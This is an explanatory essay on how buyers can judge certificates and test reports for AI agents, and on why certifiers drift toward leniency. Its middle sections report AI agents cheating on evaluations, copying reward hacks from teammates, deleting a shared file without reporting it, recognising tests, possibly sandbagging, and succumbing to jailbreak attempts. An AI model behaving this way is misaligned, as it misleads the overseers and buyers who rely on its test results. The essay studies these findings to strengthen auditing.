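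3. Check the accreditation scope. Look up the certifier in the accreditation body's directory and make sure the entry includes ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation for information security audits would not be enough. BSI illustrates the risk of confusion. The page on which it offers AIUC-1 audits advertises its accreditation by American, Dutch and British bodies, but that accreditation is for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI states this accurately, though a hurried reader could assume it covers AIUC-1 too.
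4. Read the scope statement against the purchase. "Development of analytics software in Dublin" does not cover a refund agent built in Austin. An AIUC-1 scope should name the agent, its tools, the model versions and the data it uses. KPMG's certificate, for instance, covers an internal tool that interviews the firm's own professionals, as CFO Dive reports. A client that buys advice from KPMG might never use it.
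5. Compare the dates. Check the issue and expiry dates, then ask when the last surveillance audit took place and whether it left any serious findings open. For AIUC-1, ask for the latest quarterly results, and check whether the auditor's status was still provisional on the issue date. A SOC 2 report may describe controls on a single day (Type 1) or test them over a period, often six to twelve months (Type 2). In either case, it provides no direct evidence about what happened afterwards.
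6. Look for exclusions. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 keeps a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it adopted and its reasons for omitting others. A SOC 2 report may leave out suppliers such as the company that hosts the model. It also lists controls that the customer must operate, and if the retailer doesn't operate them, the accountant's favourable opinion may not apply to its own use.

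If the certificate passes every step, the retailer knows that a recognised certifier issued it for this company and activity, and that it was valid on the day of the check.

### What accreditation does not check

Accreditation bodies examine how a certifier works by sampling its files and audits. In a year, assessors might read a few dozen files and watch a handful of audits, out of hundreds or thousands, so Vendor A's audit may never be checked. Auditors also know when an assessor is watching and may work more carefully then.

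An accreditation body doesn't repeat the certifier's work either. It can ask why an auditor accepted a settings file as proof of the 200-dollar refund limit, but it doesn't log in to vendor A's system to check that the limit is on. If vendor A faked the file well enough to fool a competent auditor, the accreditation body would probably miss the forgery too.

Accreditation bodies examine a certifier's procedures more closely than the content of the standard. They consider whether a scheme is suitable for certification, for example whether its requirements are clear enough for two auditors to reach the same result. They do not check whether companies that meet those requirements have fewer accidents. A certifier that applies a weak standard consistently, with qualified staff and good records, could still deserve its accreditation.

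## What the test results behind a certificate can show

Even a well-supervised certifier can rely on weak tests. For example, a buyer can't interpret the results of the 900-odd technical tests behind KPMG's AIUC-1 certificate without knowing what the testers tried, what they counted as a failure, and whether the tool has changed since.

### What a usable test report contains

Suppose vendor B says that its refund agent passed 5,000 tests. The retailer should ask for the report behind the claim and look for these details:

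| Detail | What the retailer should find |
|---|---|
| System and model version | The exact release of the agent, its instructions and the underlying model, with dates |
| Tools and permissions | Whether the agent could really pay refunds during the test, up to what amount, and what else it could do |
| Tasks | The kinds of request, and how many were distinct |
| Attack methods | Whether testers replayed a fixed list of attacks or changed tactics after each refusal, and how long they had |
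| Number of trials | The total, and how often the testers repeated each task |
| Definition of failure | For example, any payment above the limit, even if someone later reversed it, and how the testers detected one |
| Failures found and fixed | Every failure, including minor ones, with the repair and the result of the retest |
| Tester's access | Whether the testers saw only the agent's replies, or also its settings, logs and code |

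A test result can depend heavily on what counts as a failure. In cybersecurity tests, a model can cheat by looking up a published answer instead of hacking the target. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites two earlier audits. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and another team found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis, who works for the security company Dreadnode, audited 1,518 runs by 22 models one by one and found that 37.1% of the passes under ordinary instructions involved cheating. The three figures aren't directly comparable, because NIST divided by all logs and the others by successful runs only, and the models probably differed too. Counting cheating as failure lowers the models' average pass rate in Kouremetis's study from 41.5% to 26.1%, so the higher figure alone would mislead a reader.

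Testers also have to notice failures, since a missed failure counts as a clean trial. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports finding cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both people and language models can be unreliable at spotting cheating. He therefore plants a shortcut in the task so that software can detect an agent that takes it. A tester of the refund agent could similarly leave a manager's approval code in a file that the agent has no reason to open, and record whether the agent uses the code.

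A list of repaired failures is useful because a perfect final score can hide them. If testers find 12 ways to get an improper refund and the vendor blocks all 12, rerunning the same attacks will produce no failures. This shows the repairs work, but it is weak evidence that no other ways exist. The retailer should ask how many of the 5,000 clean trials used attacks the vendor had not seen before.

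### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose each trial has the same chance p of failure and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

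With 5,000 clean trials, the limit is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. The true rate could be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of 600 failures per million actions. With 900 trials, the limit is about 0.33%, or 3,300 per million, assuming all 900 tested for the same kind of failure.

One failure in 5,000 trials raises the limit from 0.06% to about 0.095%, a smaller increase than a vendor might fear. A vendor that reports one failure has therefore provided almost as much reassurance as a vendor with a perfect score. A buyer who insists on a perfect score gives vendors a reason to hide failures or run fewer trials.

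Testing is an expensive way to rule out very rare failures. A tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a million. If the retailer could not tolerate even one $100,000 refund, it would do better to set a fixed cap on refunds in the payment system, which a formal proof can cover, than to pay for more trials.

### When the real risk is higher than the limit

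Clean trials are weaker evidence if they resemble one another. Vendor B's 5,000 trials might consist of 50 refund scenarios that the testers ran 100 times each. If the scenario alone determined whether the agent failed, the trials would give only 50 independent results, and the limit would be about 6%, or 60,000 failures in a million actions. In practice the limit would probably be between 0.06% and 6%, because a model can respond differently to the same request.

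A tester could run hundreds of scenarios without testing a rule that matters to the buyer. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) compared ways of writing test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare. They produced 1,800 scenarios and checked them against 125 regulatory requirements. Scenarios from their own method, which starts from a structured description of the industry and its rules, covered 48.3% of the requirements. Those from a common method based on invented customers covered 33.1%.

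The rule of three also assumes that future requests will be like those in the test, but attackers deliberately search for requests that are different. In spring 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, ran a public competition with AISI. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models misbehave and succeeded 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts (Gray Swan, 2025). In a competition that ended on 27 November 2026, the success rate ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant model to 11.4% against the least resistant, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Even at 0.3%, 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. After finding a message that works, an attacker can send it again or sell it to others. The effort that skilled attackers needed before their first success is therefore more informative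 than the percentage of attempts that failed.

Finally, the buyer may use the agent in a different setting from the one tested. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that used six leading models. Some agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so if the cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. These agents were trying to pass automated checks, so the percentages may not apply to refunds. But if vendor B tested one agent alone and the retailer runs twenty that read one another's case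 notes, the test results could greatly understate the risk of cheating.

Smaller differences matter too. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent that screens new customers at a Vietnamese bank, without letting it make real decisions. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list, because a badly configured rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. A test with only English names would not have revealed the problem.

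### Why the certificate must name the model

Most vendors of agents build on another company's model, and the choice of model can greatly affect safety. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its staff wrote 25 scenarios and tested 20 models on them. In an example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), someone asks an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deletes a large file that another team is still using and finishes without reporting it.

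| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A certificate needs to identify the exact model version tested, not just the developer. An agent "powered by Gemini" could be using a model that cheated in 8.0% of runs or one that cheated in 62.8%. Even consecutive versions can differ, as the two Claude models do. A vendor that switched to a cheaper model could invalidate its test results without the retailer seeing any change.

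These figures do not measure failure rates for the retailer's own refunds, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios and the vendor's instructions and controls will affect what the agent does. In Kouremetis's study, for example, the strictest instructions against cheating reduced it from 33.0% of runs to 8.5%. Small differences between models may also be due to chance. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

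A model can also do well on one hazard and badly on another. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions, according to Faisal, but they cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A certificate should therefore name the hazards tested as well as the model. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

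### Changes between tests

An agent can change even when its model stays the same. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list many other settings that affect risk, including the agent's instructions, filters, memory and sources of information, and the rules for choosing which model handles a request. They call the resulting problem configuration drift and warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading "within days or weeks".

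AIUC-1's quarterly tests limit how long such a change can go unnoticed, but an agent can do a lot in three months. If vendor B replaced the model the day after a test and the agent took 2,000 actions a day, it would take about 180,000 actions before the next test. If the vendor gave the agent a tool for issuing gift cards in late November, after that month's test, and removed it in January, the February test would miss it. AIUC's rules call for a reassessment after such changes, but someone must first notice and report them.

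A retest can also miss a small rise in an agent's failure rate, so two clean reports in a row don't show that the rate has stayed the same. If the rate rose from almost nothing to 0.1%, a retest with 900 independent trials would find no failures about 41% of the time. With a 0.1% failure rate and a million actions a year, the retailer could expect 1,000 failures a year.

Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would examine slow-moving areas such as governance periodically, review major changes and serious incidents when they happen, and use software to monitor settings and behaviour continuously. Each finding would list the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse automatically if any of them stopped being true. Tuan and Sanyal propose a similar certificate that applies to one version of an agent and specifies its permitted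 actions, subject areas, safety rules, regulatory constraints and level of autonomy. If vendor B's certificate worked this way, the new gift card tool would immediately put the agent outside its terms.

### When a product recognises the test

Repeated tests are of little help if the product behaves differently whenever someone tests it. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that detected official emissions tests from signals such as speed and steering wheel position, and turned the emission controls fully on during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate, so more of them would not have exposed the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment, and US regulators made the scheme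 public in September 2015.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test-detecting software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, because tests often have recognisable features such as invented companies or unusually tidy problems.

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like in 76% to 89% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The researchers asked the models directly, so the results show how well a model can recognise a test when prompted, but not how often it does so unprompted or whether it then changes its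 behaviour.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing a model's written remarks about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that Sheshadri and colleagues studied 25 models and found that compliance differed by more than 1% with and without signs of observation in only five. The effect therefore seems to be real in some models and small or absent in others, and a buyer cannot tell from the certificate which kind of model it has. Recognising a test can also make a model's results either better or worse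 than its behaviour in real use. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a test because it recognises that its actions have no real consequences.

Testers cannot rely on a model's output to show that it has detected a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that, in all of them, a simple statistical tool could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity, which outside testers usually can't see.

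Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release in early 2026, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026). But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Apollo declined to issue a formal assessment because the model appeared to recognise the tests. A certifier for agents should also be able to reach no conclusion, and a buyer can ask whether the certifier has ever done so.

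Testers can also look for discrepancies, as the researchers in West Virginia did. Anthropic reran 9,000 requests that its staff had made to its coding agent, this time using Claude Opus 4.6, and found no sabotage. If the trials were independent and the check caught every case, the upper limit on the rate of sabotage would be about 0.03%. Real requests are harder to recognise as a test than invented ones. Vendor B could rerun old refund requests in the same way after removing customers' details.

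Anthropic also checked whether the model had deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities. Another model graded 1,000 transcripts, and researchers reviewed the suspicious ones and found no explicit cases. They then looked for tasks on which scores had fallen during training and found eight among about 200. Anthropic could not fully explain two of them, although it suspected harmless variation. It acknowledges that sufficiently subtle underperformance could easily escape such checks.

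### AI Assurance Levels

How much a test can establish depends on what the tester is allowed to see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable models. The levels rise from a short test of one system to permanent oversight of the whole company.

| Level | Main access | Example of a conclusion it permits | What could still be wrong |
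|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, a few weeks to a few months | Requests to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | In three weeks, the auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Practice may differ from the documents, and the company may be hiding something |
| AAL-2, at least several months | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs; records of incidents and decisions; interviews with staff | The auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its rule for releasing the model | There may be problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, or sophisticated fraud |
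| AAL-3, several years | Full access to all models, training data and decisions; continuous monitoring | The company has not carried out a hidden training run above an agreed size | Someone may have compromised the monitoring or the hardware |
| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident records across all computing systems; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Someone may have used an entirely unknown method of evasion |

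In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-2026 with some investment, but the two highest levels not yet feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Some co-authors work for AIUC and other organisations that test AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits, though not every co-author endorses every claim.

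Vendor B's refund agent would not receive one of these levels, because they apply to companies that develop models, but the retailer can still learn from the difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they check that the model they tested is the one in use, for example by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of both. Given Gray Swan's results, this check would be valuable for an agent too. The retailer could ask whether vendor B's testers did it or accepted the vendor's word.

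### The cost and risk of deep access

Developers can object that deep access costs too much and exposes their secrets. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. An auditor could also leak a model's weights (the numbers someone would need to copy it) or pass ideas to a competitor it also audits.

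On cost, they reply that cheaper audits are appropriate where a mistake would do less harm, and that automation could reduce prices. They concede that auditors may need to spend more on computing as the potential harm grows, which could cancel the savings.

Companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. During mergers, they often use "clean rooms", isolated environments for studying sensitive data, and "clean teams", whose members take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could work at the developer's offices or on monitored computers, and each auditor could see only part of the system. Contracts and professional penalties would deter leaks. Auditors could also use a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip where they can run tests without seeing the model and without the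 developer seeing the tests. Anthropic and AISI have tried this with software from OpenMined, a group that builds privacy tools, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

On-site work is more advanced. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI after the company's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. This shows that outsiders can examine sensitive material and still publish, at least when the company agrees. However, six days is much less than the months of access that AAL-2 requires.

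The reply on secrecy is fairly convincing for AAL-1 and AAL-2, which mostly rely on methods that other industries already use. The cost is a bigger obstacle for a small vendor, since $300,000 could exceed what it earns from the retailer. The model's developer could instead pay for a deep audit that every vendor using the model could cite. Vendor B would still have to test its own agent, since a model's results do not automatically apply to an agent with tools, but it could concentrate on the parts it controls, such as the refund tool, the limits and the instructions.

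## Why certifiers drift towards leniency and what corrects it

Vendors usually pay for their own audits and choose the auditor. A certifier that tests thoroughly has to charge more and fails more of its customers, so it may lose business to a competitor that tests less. Economists have modelled this pressure for decades, and a few studies have measured its effects on privacy seals, factory inspections and pollution audits.

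### When buyers cannot see quality

George Akerlof described the basic problem in a 1970 article on used cars. Suppose 100 vendors each offer a retailer an AI agent that handles refunds. Sixty of these are sound and 40 are not, but the retailer cannot tell them apart. A sound agent is worth $100,000 to the retailer and costs its vendor $85,000 to supply, while an unsound one is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. The agents are worth $68,000 on average, so the retailer will pay no more than that for one. Vendors of sound agents would lose money at this price and leave the market. Only unsound agents would then remain, and the retailer would pay at most $20,000 for one. Economists call this adverse selection, because the terms on offer attract the sellers the buyer least wants.

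A certificate could bring sound vendors back if it distinguished them well enough from unsound ones. Suppose a lenient certifier and a strict one both pass 95% of sound vendors, but the lenient one passes 50% of unsound vendors and the strict one passes 10%.

| Certifier and applicants | Sound vendors certified | Unsound vendors certified | Chance that a certified vendor is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
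| Lenient, everyone applies | 57 | 20 | 74% |
| Strict, everyone applies | 57 | 4 | 93% |
| Lenient, only half of the sound vendors apply | 28.5 | 20 | 59% |
| Strict, only half of the sound vendors apply | 28.5 | 4 | 88% |

If everyone applies to the lenient certifier, a certified agent is worth about $79,000 to the retailer on average, so sound vendors still can't cover their costs. If everyone applies to the strict certifier, the average rises to about $95,000, which is enough to cover those costs. A sound vendor might not notice a difference between the certifiers, since both pass 95% of sound vendors.

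In the third row, vendors without a certificate are slightly more likely to be sound than vendors with one, so the retailer would do slightly better to choose an uncertified vendor. About 61% of the uncertified vendors are sound. Well-known vendors may not bother to apply because buyers already trust them, while unsound vendors need the badge. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) uses probability theory to show that a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if sound sellers are more likely to hold it than unsound ones. Here 47.5% of the sound vendors hold it, compared with 50% of the unsound.

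### The TRUSTe seal

Edelman found a real case of this in TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, including those of Microsoft and eBay. He compared sites with and without the seal among roughly half a million popular ones, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer and looked for spyware.

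Of the 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed these tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts. After Edelman gave it an email address, that address received 485 messages a week from many different senders.

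TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Edelman (2006) acknowledged that two of the sites he had named, including Maxmoolah, no longer held the seal by then. TRUSTe's rules also set no limit on the amount of email, so a site could obey them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The study therefore shows that the seal was a poor guide to what users probably cared about, but not that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules. The 12% figure is high compared with the share of bad sites, but it doesn't settle whether TRUSTe misapplied them, because it could have rejected the wrong applicants.

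TRUSTe's seal seems to have become less reliable over time. Edelman checked the later behaviour of sites on old membership lists, so he had to assume that each site had always behaved the same way. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 failed, but 1.8% of those certified in January 2000 and 3.4% of those certified in January 2006 did. He argues that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which later applicants could exploit because users were slow to notice the change. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

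BBBOnLine, a competing seal program, checked applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Only three of its 287 sites (1%) failed. Edelman treats this as evidence that stricter checks work, but the numbers are too small to be sure, and among sites with downloads or sign-up forms his estimate suggested the opposite. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, and TRUSTe had several times as many members. BBBOnLine eventually closed its privacy seal to new applicants, apparently because few sites had joined.

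In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement with the web privacy certifier TRUSTe. The FTC (2015) alleged that TRUSTe had skipped promised annual recertifications more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and had misrepresented itself as a non-profit. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), TRUSTe paid $200,000 and agreed to file reports on some of its practices, without admitting wrongdoing. The allegations concern broken promises rather than a weak standard, so a certifier that promised buyers very little would be harder to accuse.

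### Why a certifier may reveal little

Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) shows that, under certain conditions, a certifier without competitors makes the most money by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum. The certifier can still collect much of the value of the trade.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that agents are worth anything from zero to $100,000, spread evenly, and the only certifier passes everyone who pays. Buyers expect a certified agent to be worth the average, $50,000. They assume an uncertified agent is the worst possible, so they will pay nothing for it. Every vendor would therefore pay almost $50,000 for a certificate that gives buyers no information about its agent. This result depends on quality being fixed. *Opacity and Honest Certification*, a 2013 paper, points out that if vendors can invest in quality, a certifier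 has to reveal something to give them a reason to invest.

Certifiers often publish less than they know. *Coarse Grades* notes that those that issue a pass or fail, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact results confidential. It also compares two American energy labels, the voluntary Energy Star, which shows only that a product met a standard, and the compulsory EnergyGuide, which gives the product's energy use and expected cost. Like Energy Star, a certificate for an AI agent usually shows only that the agent met a standard.

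Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. But in the main model of *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010), bond investors are often worse off with two rating agencies than with one. One reason for the difference is that Lizzeri's certifiers commit in advance to a rule about what they will disclose, while the rating agencies can exaggerate and their customers can hide bad results.

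### Shopping for a result

In Bolton and colleagues' model, a rating agency quotes a fee, studies the investment, and then shows the company selling it a proposed rating. The company pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors allow for the agency's incentive to inflate ratings, while others take ratings at face value. The agency inflates a rating if it can earn more from doing so than it expects to lose from damage to its reputation. It is more likely to inflate when many investors are trusting and when the company brings it a lot of business.

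Shopping can mislead buyers even if every certifier is honest. Suppose five strict certifiers each pass 10% of unsound vendors by mistake, and their mistakes are independent. An unsound vendor that tries all five and shows buyers only a pass has a 41% chance of getting a certificate:

1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41

Nearly every sound vendor also gets a certificate, so a certified vendor has a 79% chance of being sound. With a single strict certifier the figure was 93%, and it fell even though no certifier lowered its standard. If every vendor had to use two of the certifiers and publish both results, a vendor with two passes would have a 99% chance of being sound. More certifiers therefore help buyers only if vendors can't hide their failures.

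Bolton and colleagues use their model to assess several reforms. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, persuaded the three largest rating agencies to charge for their initial analysis before producing a rating. In the model, payment in advance removes the reward for a generous rating, but issuers can still keep bad ratings secret, so agencies would also have to disclose every rating an issuer ordered. Even then, an agency paid in advance has little reason to spend money on accuracy, so someone has to check its methods. In AI certification, the three reforms would require vendors to pay whether or not their agents passed, certifiers to publish failures, and an outsider to examine the tests.

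The theory has some support from observational data. Bolton and colleagues cite one study in which the quality of corporate bond ratings declined as a third agency, Fitch, became a stronger competitor. Another found that ratings of mortgage securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom.

The author of a standard can also shop for an organisation to endorse it. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) explains that a tough organisation is less likely to approve the standard, but its approval persuades more users. Authors of attractive standards can choose a friendlier organisation and make fewer concessions to users, such as free use of patents, because people want the standard anyway. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, found this pattern in practice. The organisations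 friendliest to authors demanded fewer concessions and tended to attract better standards.

A friendly forum is weak evidence against a standard. Competing companies adopted the Model Context Protocol, for example, while it still belonged to Anthropic. But an unknown author gains little credibility from a friendly forum, since users have no other reason to trust the document.

### Who pays the auditor and who chooses

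Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined whether it matters who pays for an audit. They analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009, all by one large auditing company. The auditors looked for violations of rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety, and reported an average of 6.5 per audit. Comparing audits of the same factory let the researchers separate the effect of the auditors from lasting differences between factories.

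| Circumstance | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand buying the goods | 8% fewer |
| Someone from an earlier audit of the factory returned | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| One more training course for the best-trained auditor | 2% more |
| An auditor with a graduate degree | No clear difference |
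| Unannounced visit | No clear difference |

The researchers counted the violations auditors reported and could not know how many the auditors missed. They also did not randomize who paid for an audit or which auditors went, although the company mostly assigned auditors by language and availability. The effects are modest, but training made a noticeable difference. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. A buyer could reasonably ask about an AI auditor's training and how many times the same person has audited the vendor.

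The effect of payment may have been small partly because the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a supplier that paid usually could not look for a more lenient auditor. Suppliers have more power when they also appoint the auditor. Human Rights Watch reports that auditors described requests to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones only orally or by email.

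Making buyers pay for certification is not an obvious solution to leniency. Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that a certifier has a reason to obstruct transparency when buyers pay, but not when sellers do. When sellers pay, buyers can also learn something from a missing certificate, because a seller who declines to get one may be hiding poor quality. A buyer learns nothing about quality from its own decision not to order a test. This argument depends on the certifier being honest, so it supports letting sellers pay but not letting them choose the auditor or hide the result.

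### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the rules for some factories but not others.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the plant's water and air, and reports to the regulator. The rules barred auditors from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. But plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000. Many auditors apparently did not take all the measurements.

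The researchers studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half, 233, for new rules in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit.
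3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They typically came about ten days after the auditor. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also repeated some readings under the old rules, without warning the auditors, and found that ordinary audits were unreliable. Auditors had reported that particles in boiler smoke were within the legal limit at 93% of plants, and just below it at 73%. The colleges found that only 41% were within the limit and 19% were just below it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

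The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Several auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution under the new ones, so better auditors cannot explain the whole result. The auditors' readings for smoke particles still fell just below the limit more often than the colleges' readings did, which shows that some false reporting continued.

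About six months after the final audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants under the old rules, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because of cleaner water. Part of this difference comes from a few extreme readings at plants under the old rules. The researchers believe those readings were genuine, but when they capped them, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

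The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator penalised them more often. It threatened to close plants, or cut off their power, in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just over the limit. More accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result had serious consequences. Similarly, if a retailer would buy an AI agent whatever the audit found, an accurate audit would give the vendor little reason to improve the agent.

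Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that each part needs the others. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could pocket the higher pay or share it with the plant. Back-checks would have less effect if plants could still reward a lenient auditor with more work. Auditors reported more pollution as soon as accuracy affected their pay, which suggests the bonus helped. However, the researchers did not randomise its timing.

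They estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that auditors and back-checkers might eventually collude.

An AI certification scheme could adopt much the same arrangement. Vendors would pay into a fund, the scheme would assign their auditors at random, and a second laboratory would retest one in five certified agents without notice. The US government already makes similar checks on hospital accreditors. Because agents change so often, the second laboratory would need access to the version the auditor tested.

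A tester can plant a fault more easily in an AI agent than in a factory. Rahman (2012), in a theoretical paper cited by Duflo and colleagues, proposes secretly changing what an inspector is supposed to observe and seeing whether the inspector reports it. A scheme could give its auditors an agent with the refund limit switched off and record how many notice. Auditors could not prepare for these checks as they can for witness audits.

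### When reputation is enough

The risk of losing buyers' trust, and therefore vendors' fees, can keep a certifier honest if exposure is likely and expensive enough. Suppose a certifier would earn an extra $30,000 by passing an unsound vendor, but would lose $200,000 in future profits if buyers found out. Honesty is then more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 15%.

Several conditions make a good reputation worth protecting:

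- Buyers learn about failures and can trace them to the certifier. A retailer that loses money on improper refunds may keep quiet about it, or blame the model.
- Buyers care whether the certificate is accurate. Bolton and colleagues suggest that some investors trust ratings because regulations require them to buy highly rated investments. A purchasing department that only has to record that a certificate exists has a similar reason not to look further.
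- The certifier expects to earn more in the future than it can gain by cheating now. In a two-period version of the ratings model, agencies inflate ratings if future profits matter less to them than current ones, for example near the end of a boom.
- No single customer is so important that the certifier can't afford to fail it.

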